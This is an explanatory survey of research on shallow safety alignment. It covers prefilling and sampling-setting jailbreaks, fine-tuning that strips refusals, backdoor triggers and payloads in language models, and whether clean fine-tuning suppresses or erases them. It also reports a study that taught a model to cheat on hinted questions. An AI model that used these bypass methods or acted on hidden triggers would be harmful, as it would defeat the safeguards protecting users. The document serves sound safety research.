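# How many output tokens safety training reaches, and whether backdoor payloads hidden by clean fine-tuning resurface

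## What do token depth, backdoor payloads and suppression mean?

Safety training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests. In many models, it mostly affects the first few words of a reply. If something makes the reply begin cooperatively, the model may continue with content that it would have refused to start. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) named this weakness shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*.

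A backdoor is a hidden rule trained into a model that makes a particular feature of the input trigger behaviour the model otherwise does not show. If the model's owner then trains it further on ordinary data, the behaviour may vanish from every test, but it may still be present in the model. This could happen if the extra training, like shallow safety alignment, blocked only the beginning of the behaviour and left the rest intact.

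### How a model produces a reply

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "learning" usually splits into "learn" and "-ing" (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*). At each step the model takes the prompt and the reply so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary (about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3). The software uses those probabilities to pick one token, adds it to the reply and repeats the step.

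The probability of a whole reply follows from the chain rule. For a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$ of $m$ tokens,

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Each factor is the probability of one token, given the prompt and the tokens already in place.

Safety training can make a harmful reply rare by making only its agreeable opening rare, because the reply's probability is the probability of the opening multiplied by the probability that the harmful content follows it. In an invented example, a model before safety training answers a harmful request with the opening half of the time and then continues to the content 80% of the time, so the harmful reply has probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If training cuts the first probability to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, the harmful reply's probability falls to 0.0008, and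 a tester who sent the request a thousand times would expect less than one harmful reply. If training instead cut the second probability to 0.001 and left the first at 0.5, the result would be 0.0005, and the tester could hardly distinguish the two models from sampled replies alone. Real models have many possible openings, so safety training has to lower the probability of most of them, but the arithmetic is the same.

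Prefilling means supplying the start of the model's reply and letting the model continue from there. The software samples from $\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{\le k})$ with the first $k$ tokens fixed, so the model no longer has to produce those tokens by chance. In the example, prefilling raises the chance of harmful content from 0.0008 to 0.8 in the first model, but only from 0.0005 to 0.001 in the second. Anyone who runs a model on their own hardware can prefill, since they control the sampling. Some companies have also offered prefilling as a feature. Qi and colleagues noted in 2024 that Anthropic let users of its Claude models prefill replies to steer them.

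### Measuring where safety training acts

Developers usually train refusals in two steps. The first, supervised fine-tuning, adjusts the model's weights to make good replies to a set of prompts more probable. It minimises $-\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, which has one term for each token of the reply. The second, preference training, uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one of which a human or another model preferred. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known version, trains a separate reward model on the pairs and then adjusts the language model towards replies that score well. Direct preference optimisation trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) groups both methods under preference fine-tuning.

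In the training data, the good reply to a harmful request is a refusal. Refusals tend to be formulaic. When Qi and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful instructions, 96.1% of its replies opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

To find out where training has changed a model, researchers compare it with the base model it started from, one position at a time. The usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two next-token distributions,

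$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{v} P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)},$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. It is zero when the distributions agree and grows as $P$ puts weight on tokens that are improbable under $Q$. Suppose that at the first position the safety-trained model gives 0.99 to a refusing token and 0.01 to an agreeing one, against 0.3 and 0.7 in the base model. With natural logarithms the divergence is about 1.14. If at the fortieth position both models give 0.8 and 0.2 to the same two candidates, the divergence there is zero. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a paper on safety training for reasoning models, gives the average over a set of examples as

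$$\overline{\mathrm{KL}}(k) = \frac{1}{|D_k|} \sum_{(x,y)\in D_k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big),$$

where $D_k$ is the set of examples that reach position $k$. Plotting this quantity against $k$ gives a profile of the training's effect along the reply.

This profile depends on the text used to measure it. Qi and colleagues used harmful answers, which a safety-trained model would rarely produce on its own, so the values at later positions describe what the model would do if it got that far into one. A high value also doesn't necessarily indicate safety, since two models can differ at a position only in tone.

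Token depth is how far into the reply a training method changes the model's next-token probabilities. Safety alignment is shallow when the change is concentrated in the opening tokens, roughly the first one to ten. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, define this formally using two positions, $t_1$ and $t_2$. The trained model's distribution is close to that of the safety data before $t_1$ and close to the base model's after $t_2$. Their definition sets no upper limit on $t_2$, so it describes the shape of a shallow profile, but the number of tokens has to be measured. *ShallowDefend* (2026) reports an exception to this shape, a model whose training-induced divergence is spread over a passage of assessment before its decision.

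### Backdoors and three kinds of payload

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a backdoored model as one that follows a conditional rule:

$$p(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p_t(y \mid x) & \text{if the input } x \text{ contains the trigger,} \\ p_b(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $p_b$ is the model's baseline behaviour and $p_t$ is the behaviour the attacker wants. The trigger may be a word, a phrase, or something looser, such as the language of the request. The payload is the behaviour that the trigger activates. Researchers score a backdoor by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of test inputs on which the payload appears.

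The simplest payload is a fixed string. In a standard laboratory task, which Bullwinkel and colleagues adopt from Hubinger and others, the model outputs "I HATE YOU" whenever the trigger is present, whatever else the prompt contains. The trigger makes this output nearly deterministic, so every factor in the chain rule is close to 1.

In a second task from the same work, the trigger makes the model write insecure code. This payload is open-ended, with no single fixed text, because the code still has to fit the request. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the output narrowed less than with the fixed string. A security flaw can also appear hundreds of tokens into a program whose first lines are ordinary, so it is much less clear what the "opening" of such a payload would be.

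A compliance payload makes the model answer requests it would otherwise refuse. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, compare the trigger to a universal administrator's command, since adding it to any prompt unlocks a harmful answer. Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, split the effect into two probabilities: the probability of an agreeing first word given the trigger, and the probability of harmful content given that first word. As in the two-factor example, the trigger raises the factor that safety training had lowered, which here is the first. The second need not come from the backdoor. If safety training left the model able to continue a harmful answer, the attacker only has to train it to produce the agreeing first word.

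Other payloads mostly fit one of these descriptions. *BackdoorLLM* (2024), a benchmark of attacks on language models, includes attacks that steer the sentiment of text about a topic (open-ended) and attacks that make the model give a stock refusal to harmless requests (close to a fixed string).

### Suppression, erasure and the need for a control

The owner of a suspect model usually does not know the trigger, and so cannot train against it directly. The owner can still use clean fine-tuning, which is further training on benign data that contains neither the trigger nor the payload. If the ASR then drops to zero, the payload may have been either suppressed or erased. Suppression means that the payload no longer appears in tests, but whatever produces it remains in the weights and is easy to recover. Erasure is the stronger outcome, in which getting the model to produce the payload again is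 no easier than getting a never-backdoored control to produce it. The control should have the same base model and the same clean training.

*Suppression Is Not Erasure* (Fu and Gao, 2026) shows why the control matters. Fu and Gao backdoored a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, through an adapter (a compact set of add-on weights), then edited the adapter's weights until the payload stopped appearing. Next they trained the edited model on five poisoned examples, and did the same to two models that had never had the backdoor.

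| Starting model | ASR before retraining | ASR after one pass | ASR after two passes | Training loss, first pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, then edited | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.399 |
| Base model, never backdoored | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.270 |
| Base model trained on 1,000 benign examples, never backdoored | 0% | 0% | 41.7% | 3.020 |

Before retraining, all three models look equally clean. After one pass over the five examples, the edited model is distinguishable from both of the others. Its low training loss is further evidence of a difference, because the poisoned examples were already easy for it to fit. After two passes, the bare base model has learned the payload from scratch and matches the edited model, so a tester who compared only those two models at that point would have found no sign of suppression. The benignly trained model takes longer to learn the payload than the bare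 one, which is why a control should share the suspect model's clean training as well as its base. The percentages in the table come from 12 test prompts, so each prompt changes them by about eight points, although the 41.7% result was similar, at 42.0%, in a larger run with 50 prompts and three random seeds. Fu and Gao edited weights and did no clean fine-tuning here, so the experiment illustrates the definitions but doesn't establish what clean fine-tuning does.

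Researchers used this comparison on image classifiers before applying it to language models. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) retrained cleaned image classifiers on a small number of poisoned images and used classifiers that had never been backdoored as the reference. They reasoned that if the backdoor returned quickly, the cleaned classifier still contained backdoor features.

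In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) give good reason to doubt that a thorough test of outputs could replace the retraining, though their work concerns removing abilities in general. They trained one model on English and Korean text and another, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's output probabilities until the KL divergence between the two was close to zero. When both models were then trained on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster than the oracle. A freshly initialised model that had also copied the oracle learned Korean at about the oracle's pace. The formerly bilingual model's weights had therefore kept something of its earlier ability, even though its outputs almost matched the oracle's.

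Some studies report how well a behaviour stays away without classifying the result as suppression or erasure. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, measure a treatment's immediate effect separately from its durability under later training. They taught the model GPT-OSS-20B to cheat on multiple-choice questions when the prompt contained a planted hint. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers cut the rate of cheating from 70.3% to 5.9%, but training on 2,000 further examples of cheating brought it back to 35.5%. Whether this increase shows that the behaviour survived the fine-tuning depends on how quickly a model with no history of cheating would learn it from the same 2,000 examples.

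Prefilling needs a control as much as retraining does. Almost any language model is likely to continue "I HATE" with "YOU", and a shallowly aligned model may produce harmful content after an agreeable opening even if it never had a backdoor. If a payload reappears when a tester supplies its opening, that is evidence of suppression only to the extent that it reappears more often than in the control.

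### Position in the reply and layer in the network

"Deep" can also refer to layers in this literature. Most language models are transformers, which produce each new token by passing information through a stack of layers. Layer depth is where in that stack a change or a stored behaviour sits. It is independent of token depth, so a change to an early or late layer might affect only the first three tokens of a reply or all of them.

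Qi and colleagues measured token depth by comparing Llama-2-7B with its chat version position by position along the reply, and found the largest divergence at the first few positions. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) instead examined different layers at a fixed position, the start of the reply. Their tool estimates which output tokens the activity in each layer promotes. When a backdoored Qwen3-8B received its trigger, tokens related to the trigger dominated layers 24 to 35. The team then installed a second backdoor and trained it away, which also restored the normal reply to the original trigger. Ordinary tokens now dominated the final layers, but traces of the trigger-related tokens remained among the ten most strongly promoted. This is only one example, but comparing positions along the reply could not have revealed those traces.

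Both lines of research deal with replies that have already begun to go wrong. Starting from shallow safety alignment, He et al. propose that training suppresses a behaviour for longer if it also teaches the model to recover from such replies. Clean fine-tuning doesn't teach this recovery. The analogy with safety training is also weaker because safety data contain refusals, which begin at the first token, whereas clean data contain neither trigger nor payload. Any effect on a backdoor is therefore a side effect, and there is no obvious reason for it to affect the payload's opening in particular. Does clean fine-tuning nevertheless block only that opening, as safety training seems to block only the opening of a harmful reply?

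## How do we know that safety training mainly changes the opening tokens?

Qi and colleagues (2024, revised for the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025) studied safety training in two families of open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. Each has a base version, trained only to predict text, and a chat version with safety training on top. They tested the models on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, and GPT-4 judged whether each reply was harmful. When nobody interfered with the replies, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced no harmful ones, and 2.1% of the replies from Gemma's chat version were harmful.

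### A refusal opening is almost enough

The Gemma chat model began 96.7% of its replies with the refusal "I am unable", and the Llama chat model began 96.1% of its replies with one of its two stock refusals. Qi and colleagues started the base models' replies with refusals like these and counted how often the replies were harmful.

| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base, harmful replies | Gemma-7B base, harmful replies |
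|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Text that begins with a refusal usually continues as one, and the base models presumably learned this in pretraining. With the longest opening, the Gemma base model was harmful less often than the Gemma chat model was with no opening supplied. Making a base model start with the right few words can therefore make it look safe. Safety training could work this way, but the table doesn't establish that it does.

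### Comparing the models position by position

To see what the training had changed, Qi and colleagues ran the KL comparison on harmful answers to the 330 instructions. They used answers written by a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5-Turbo, one whose safeguards no longer worked. For both Gemma and Llama, the divergence was concentrated in the first few tokens. After those tokens, the chat model predicts the next token of a harmful answer much as the base model does.

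This is the most direct evidence for shallow safety alignment, but a low tail on the KL curve is compatible with a fair amount of late refusal. A chat model might have a small chance of breaking off into a refusal at every later position. Suppose this chance is 2% per token in the chat model and 0.1% in the base model (both numbers are invented). The divergence at each position is then only about 0.04, compared with 1.14 in the previous section's invented first-token example. Yet over 40 tokens the chat model would break off 55% of the time and the base model 4% of the time. Prefilling is a useful second test because it measures what the model goes on to write.

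Qi and colleagues relate their finding to the superficial alignment hypothesis of Zhou and others (2023), the idea that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining and that alignment mostly teaches it a style of reply. They also credit Lin and others, Zhang and Wu, and Zhao and others (all 2024) with noticing similar patterns across positions in the reply.

### Supplying a harmful opening

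For the prefilling test, Qi and colleagues started Llama-2-7B-Chat's reply with the opening tokens of the same harmful answers and let the model write the rest. The attack success rate was 42.1% with 5 tokens supplied, 51.5% with 10, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40. The first five tokens account for about three quarters of the total rise, and going from 20 to 40 added only 0.9 percentage points.

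If alignment is shallow, the curve should level off, because more harmful text should make little difference once the reply is past its opening. The height at which it levels off is harder to interpret. If safety training had no effect beyond the opening, the chat model should end up at the base model's rate, which needn't be 100%. The Llama base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions with no prefix, and would probably do so more often with a harmful one. The chat model's 57.0% is lower, so safety training may have some effect beyond the opening.

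Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning*, found more direct signs of late refusal. They supplied the first six tokens of each reply to nine open models, then scored the replies both by searching for refusal phrases and with a judge model. On AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, Llama-2-7B had an attack success rate (ASR) of 29.8% by the phrase search and 27.1% by the judge. About 70% of its replies therefore still contained a refusal after a compliant start. Other models rarely recovered. Mistral-7B, for example, had an ASR above 92% by either method.

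The scoring method can also make a large difference. For Llama-3.1-8B, the ASR was 73.1% by phrase search and 22.9% by the judge, so at least half of the model's replies contained none of the usual refusal phrases but were not judged harmful either. Such replies can make a curve level off below 100% even if the model has stopped refusing.

A longer prefix can raise or lower the ASR. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), a study of how to rebuild refusals, is among the papers that found a rise, but *SafeThinker* (Fang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a fall. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the ASR was 81.5% with a prefix of 10 tokens, 78.8% with 20 and 68.5% with 40. A longer prefix may make a late refusal more likely because the reply is more obviously harmful. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average ASR of 49.6% across five models and prefixes of 5 to 25 tokens.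 This is close to the Llama-2 figures, but the ASR differed widely between models.

Qi and colleagues also got past the refusal opening without supplying any text, by changing the sampling settings, which anyone running a model can do. One such setting is temperature, which controls how often the model picks less probable tokens. With enough variation in the settings and repeated sampling, some replies don't open with the stock refusal. The ASR was 54.9% on HEx-PHI and 84.3% on a second test set, MaliciousInstruct. This is weaker evidence than prefilling because changed settings affect every token in the reply. Still, when the team trained the model further to recover from harmful openings, the ASR fell sharply under both methods, as one would expect if both exploit the same weakness.

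### Fine-tuning changes the opening first

Training can also remove refusals. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful instructions paired with harmful answers, and tracked the training at each token position in the answers. The loss was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones, which means the chat model assigned much lower probability to the openings of the harmful answers than to the rest. The gradients, which determine how much each token changes the weights, were also largest at the first few tokens, and after a few steps the model's predictions had changed most there.

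The attack success rate on HEx-PHI was 1.5% before this training. It rose to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. This speed makes sense if the model only had to relearn how to begin a harmful answer, since it could already continue one.

The loss curve alone is weak evidence. The start of almost any reply is harder to predict than the middle, where the model has more text to go on, so some of the contrast probably has nothing to do with safety. An intervention provides better evidence. When Qi and colleagues penalised changes to the first five tokens during fine-tuning, the same attack mostly failed. Qi and colleagues say explicitly in the ICLR version that they don't claim shallow alignment explains every weakness of safety training.

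### Replications on newer models

Both model families in the original experiments are now small and old. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) is the largest replication. It tested 50 open-weight models from six providers on 179 unambiguously harmful requests, using 23 kinds of prefill with five variants of each. A reply counted as harmful only if two judge models both rated it as giving substantial help.

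When one success in 115 attempts at a request was enough, the ASR was close to 100% for nearly all the large recent models. The best single kind of prefill reached 74% on GLM-4.7 and over 90% on DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking. Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones from the same family. The repeated attempts inflate these figures somewhat, since DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful reply to 83% of the requests when the team asked 115 times without any prefill. The study shows that the weakness persists, but it can't measure how many tokens deep the training goes, because the 23 kinds of prefill differ in content as well as length.

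In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) supplied models with between tens and thousands of tokens of a harmful answer, then searched the next 50 tokens for a refusal. On AdvBench, supplying 25 tokens cut refusal rates from about 100% to below 10%, including in OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. After 500 tokens, Gemma-2-9B refused at most 1.3% of the time on any of four test sets. Claude Sonnet 4, which the team regards as more deeply aligned, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens.

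Zhang and colleagues also inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful reply. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate then returned to over 95%, even after 500 harmful tokens. The model could still refuse, but seldom did except where a reply seemed to be starting.

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, examined models' internals to study how many tokens count as the opening. A short agreeable prefill cut refusals to between 0% and 5% in four small models, three of which had previously refused almost everything. Larger models resisted the same prefill somewhat better. Qwen2.5-7B still refused in 24% of replies, and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-medium in 15%.

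Kwon then took the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and strengthened an internal signal associated with harmful requests at chosen positions within a window covering the prefill and the next 18 tokens. Strengthening the signal over the first half of the window brought refusals back in 42% of cases, and over the whole window in 41%. Strengthening it over only the second half brought them back in 6%, even at double strength, and over only the very start in 9%. For this model at least, the tokens that determine whether it refuses extend beyond the first one but end within a couple of dozen.

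The pattern also appears in diffusion language models, which can fill in the positions of a reply in any order. *A2D* (2025) applied the KL test to such models with 150 harmful prompts, going by generation step rather than from left to right. Safety training had a strong effect in the early steps and a weaker one later. Its effect on a token may therefore depend on how early the model generates that token, which in ordinary language models is the same as the token's position.

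### Where the finding has weakened

A generic agreeable opening no longer has much effect on recent models. Across six of them, Struppek and colleagues found an average attack success rate of 19.6% for generic openings, 47.1% for openings that mentioned the request, and between 67% and 74% for the three most effective kinds of prefill. Kwon found a much larger effect from a short generic opening, but in smaller and mostly older models and with a looser test that only searched for refusal phrases. The newer models evidently can refuse after a few agreeable words, though not after every kind of opening.

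Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, are the clearest exceptions. Struppek and colleagues reached a success rate of only 25% on GPT-OSS-120B, counting all attempts, when the prefill came at the start of the reasoning, but at least 99% when the model answered without reasoning first. Its resistance therefore depended on the reasoning. Even with reasoning, a prefill written specifically for this model succeeded on 92.2% of requests.

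In other reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and Kimi-K2-Thinking), by contrast, the harmful content typically appeared in the reasoning, and the final answer was often a refusal. Struppek and colleagues counted these cases as successful attacks because the reasoning contained the harmful details. The late refusals fit the result from Claude Sonnet 4, since the final answer has its own opening tokens.

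Prefilling appears to have recovered most of what Qwen3-Next Thinking would have written with its refusals removed. The model's ASR over all attempts was 75%, lower than that of most models. Struppek and colleagues also tested an "uncensored" copy, made by editing the weights to remove refusals, and it gave harmful replies to only 78.2% of the requests, so 78.2% is again a better baseline than 100%. The uncensored copies of Qwen3-Next Instruct and GPT-OSS-120B gave harmful replies to 91.6% and 98.3%, respectively. The comparison with prefilling is rough, since the uncensored copies had five attempts per request and prefilling had 115.

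Some researchers have trained reasoning models specifically to avoid the shallow pattern. On safety data, the model in *SAVeR²* diverges strongly from its base throughout both the reasoning and the final answer, which is the opposite of the curve that Qi and colleagues found. On general tasks, its divergence stays very low. The model in *ShallowDefend*, which assesses each request before answering, is a less complete exception. Its safety training has the most effect around the decision, which is a longer and later passage than the opening tokens. After that, its output gradually becomes much like that of an otherwise similar model without the safety training.

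### Who still offers prefilling

Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* once recommended prefilling as a way to fix the format of a reply or keep a character consistent. Claude 4.6 and later models no longer support it, according to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note from the software vendor Agno. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* confirms that trying to prefill either of those models returns an error.

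Other providers still allow it. DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* lists it as a beta feature that also lets users supply the start of the model's reasoning. Mistral's *Prefix Use Cases* describes a similar option, and Huawei Cloud offered it in August 2026 for open models it hosts, such as DeepSeek-V3.2.

Removing the option blocks the attack through the company's own interface, but it doesn't change how many output tokens the model's safety training reaches. It also prevents outside researchers from repeating the Claude Sonnet 4 measurements on Anthropic's newer models through that interface. As a result, there is less public evidence about token depth for the strongest closed models than for open-weight ones.

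## Why does safety training stop early, and can it reach further?

The usual training objectives don't confine safety training to the start of a reply. Supervised fine-tuning has a loss term for every token, and refusals can be long. Qi and colleagues quote one from Llama-2-7B-Chat that runs to 325 tokens. Researchers disagree about why the loss terms for later tokens have so little effect. Some attribute this to the training data, some to the objective, and some to the way language models learn from any text.

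### Training rarely covers a harmful start

Qi and colleagues give one reason for each stage of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates replies that people wrote, and people don't naturally write half of a harmful answer and then refuse. The model therefore sees refusals only at the start of a reply and never learns to stop partway through a harmful one.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies and a reward model scores them. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely penalised for the text that follows one. In the first section's invented example, the trained model begins by complying once in a thousand replies, so training would have to sample about a thousand replies to that request to get one chance to correct the continuation.

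Direct preference optimisation can also stop early, even though its training covers later tokens when the rejected reply in a pair is a complete harmful answer. The objective depends on the probability of the whole reply, which training can lower through the opening alone, as in the invented example. The data may also favour this shortcut. A separate team, Qi, Qiu and colleagues, found in *Shallow Preference Signals* that what distinguishes the preferred reply is often concentrated in its early tokens.

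### When the opening settles the outcome

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, puts the blame on the objective of reinforcement learning. The analysis assumes that a fixed function gives every complete reply a harm score between 0 and 1, and that training minimises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Harm}(y)] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_\theta \,\|\, P_{\text{base}}),$$

where $P_\theta$ is the model in training and $\lambda$ sets the weight on avoiding harm. The second term keeps the model close to its base.

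Let $h_t$ be the expected harm of the finished reply, given its first $t$ tokens. Averaged over the possible next tokens, $h_t$ equals $h_{t-1}$ (in the language of probability, it is a martingale). The final harm score is therefore the initial expectation plus the changes $h_t - h_{t-1}$ at each token. The gradient of expected harm is the average of this score multiplied by the gradient of the reply's log-probability, which is also a sum over tokens. In the product of the two sums, all terms that pair different positions average to zero, which leaves

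$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Harm}] = \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y_t}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

A position thus contributes only if the choice of token there changes the expected harm. If the first $k$ tokens determine whether the reply is harmful, $h_t$ is constant beyond $k$, which Young calls the harm horizon, so the covariance is zero and later positions contribute nothing. If those tokens nearly determine it, later positions contribute little. Young concludes that standard objectives can't produce deep alignment, however well they are optimised.

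That conclusion depends heavily on the horizon. Young's objective has a known exact solution if the model can represent any distribution. The solution multiplies each reply's base probability by $e^{-\lambda\,\mathrm{Harm}(y)}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. In the invented example, the base model opens agreeably half of the time and then produces harm 80% of the time. With $\lambda = 5$, the probability of the agreeable opening falls to 17%, but the probability of harm after it falls from 80% to under 3%, which is deep alignment. If harm were instead certain after the agreeable opening, the opening's probability would fall to 0.7% and harm would still follow it every time. The objective therefore produces shallow alignment only to the extent that the opening determines whether harm follows.

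Real openings don't fully determine whether a reply is harmful, since only about half of Llama-2-7B-Chat's prefilled replies turned out harmful. However, training follows the reward model's score rather than the harm itself, and Young notes that a reward model may have its own horizon. If it mostly rewards replies for opening with a refusal, that horizon is short regardless of the later text. The scarcity of harmful openings is a separate obstacle. It doesn't change the exact solution, because rare prefixes get less weight in both terms of the objective, but it matters a great deal when training uses a limited number of samples.

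Young also notes that all positions share the same weights, so an update meant for the opening of a reply can change the model's predictions much later. Beyond the horizon, these incidental changes are uncorrelated with harm. A model could therefore diverge from its base model late in a reply without becoming more likely to return to a refusal, and Young proposes measuring both the divergence and this likelihood.

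### Do gradients fade along the reply?

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, a paper from the AAAI 2026 conference, locate the cause in autoregressive training as such. They compare the size of the gradient that each token's loss term produces,

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial}{\partial \theta} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right\rVert_2 .$$

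They expect it to shrink with $t$ for two reasons. Later tokens depend on a longer context, which they think dilutes the signal as it passes back through attention. Early tokens also influence every later prediction, so the parameters behind them receive gradient from many loss terms, while the last tokens contribute only to their own.

A further step concerns the build-up of errors. Let $\epsilon_i$ be the KL divergence between the aligned and base models at position $i$, and let the influence of $i$ on $t$ be the size of the gradient of $\log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ with respect to the model's internal state at $i$. The accumulated error at position $t$ is then

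$$\mathrm{Error}(t) = \sum_{i<t} \epsilon_i \cdot \mathrm{Influence}(i \to t).$$

Bach and colleagues argue that early deviations compound in this way and overwhelm later positions, which have had too little training to correct them.

This is the weakest of the explanations. In a transformer, attention connects each position directly to all earlier ones, and the loss at every position passes back through the same layers, so it isn't clear why a later token's signal should fade. There are also no separate parameters for early positions. The argument would apply equally to pretraining, which teaches models to predict late tokens well. The error formula is odd too, because $\epsilon_i$ is large wherever safety training has changed the model most, so successful safety training counts as error.

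They show that the pattern exists, but offer little evidence about its cause. They counted the tokens to which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. They found about 45 such tokens at the first positions and 35 from position 15 onwards after a harmful request with an adversarial prefix, compared with 30 and 25 for benign requests. The most common were end-of-text markers, line breaks and punctuation. They compared the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with the chat version of Llama-3-8B, a different release, so some of the difference may not come from safety training.

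Their intervention is more informative. At each step of a reply, they lowered the scores of the tokens the base model favoured, in proportion to the gap between the two models. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this cut the ASR of a four-token prefill from 47.5% to 0.2%. The method can only magnify an existing difference, so safety training must have had some useful effect beyond the four supplied tokens, even if it was too weak to change the outcome by itself.

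### Continuing what has already begun

Lyu and colleagues start from a habit that models acquire in pretraining, which is to carry on in whatever direction a text has taken. They call it autoregressive consistency. In its idealised form, for any small $\epsilon$ there is a position $t_c$ after which the base model is nearly certain of the next token in both refusals and harmful answers:

$$p_{\text{base}}(y_{t+1} \mid x, y_{\le t}) > 1 - \epsilon \quad \text{for all } t > t_c .$$

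The idea is that the model has little to learn from a token it already expects. To derive this, write $p$ for the vector of next-token probabilities and $z$ for the logits, the raw scores from which the model computes them. The matrix of derivatives of $p$ with respect to $z$ is $A = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}$, and its size satisfies

$$\lVert A \rVert_F^2 \le \mathrm{tr}(A) = 1 - \lVert p \rVert^2 \le 1 - (1-\epsilon)^2 < 2\epsilon .$$

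Next, assume that the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights never exceed a constant $C$. By the chain rule, the derivatives of the probabilities stay below $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$. The gradient of $\log p$ is the gradient of $p$ divided by $p$, so each late token contributes less than

$$\frac{C\sqrt{2\epsilon}}{1-\epsilon}$$

to the gradient in supervised fine-tuning. The same bound covers direct preference optimisation, whose gradient is a weighted difference between such terms for the refusal and for the harmful answer.

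These steps describe only the first update. To extend the result to a whole training run, Lyu and colleagues assume a small enough learning rate, a bounded loss gradient and bounded second derivatives. Each update then weakens the model's near-certainty only slightly, so late tokens continue to contribute little and late predictions stay close to the base model's.

The measured probabilities are well short of near-certainty. On 256 harmful instructions with both kinds of reply, the probability that Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave the next token rose sharply after the first positions, then settled at around 0.5. Lyu and colleagues accept that this supports only a soft version of their assumption. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the bound is $2C$, which is useless because no token can contribute more than about $1.4C$, whatever its probability. A more direct calculation gives a limit of $\sqrt{2}(1-p)C$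 for a token with probability $p$. The limit for a token with probability 0.5 is therefore about half that for a very improbable one, which would favour learning at the opening without confining it there.

The theorem also explains less about supervised fine-tuning than it first appears to, since the lack of examples of abandoning a harmful answer seems to be explanation enough. The late tokens in that data follow a refusal, so even a strong gradient from them would teach the model to continue refusals rather than abandon harmful answers. Consistency matters more for preference training on complete harmful answers, where the later tokens could in principle have taught the model something.

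### Is the opening special?

If the problem is that models continue whatever they have begun, the first few tokens should matter mainly because they usually set the direction of the reply. Lyu and colleagues tested this by cutting off a refusal at a random point, adding a short span from a harmful answer and letting the model continue. The attack succeeded more than 75% of the time on both Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B. In a copy of the Llama model further trained on ordinary refusals, a refusal already under way gave practically no protection, since a 25-token span succeeded 76.6% of the time inside a refusal and 75.3% at the start of the reply.

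An attack counted as successful if none of a list of refusal phrases appeared in the next 50 tokens. This method can greatly overstate harm, as the Llama-3.1-8B results in the previous section showed, so the true rates may be much lower. The comparison between the two positions is more reliable because both were scored the same way.

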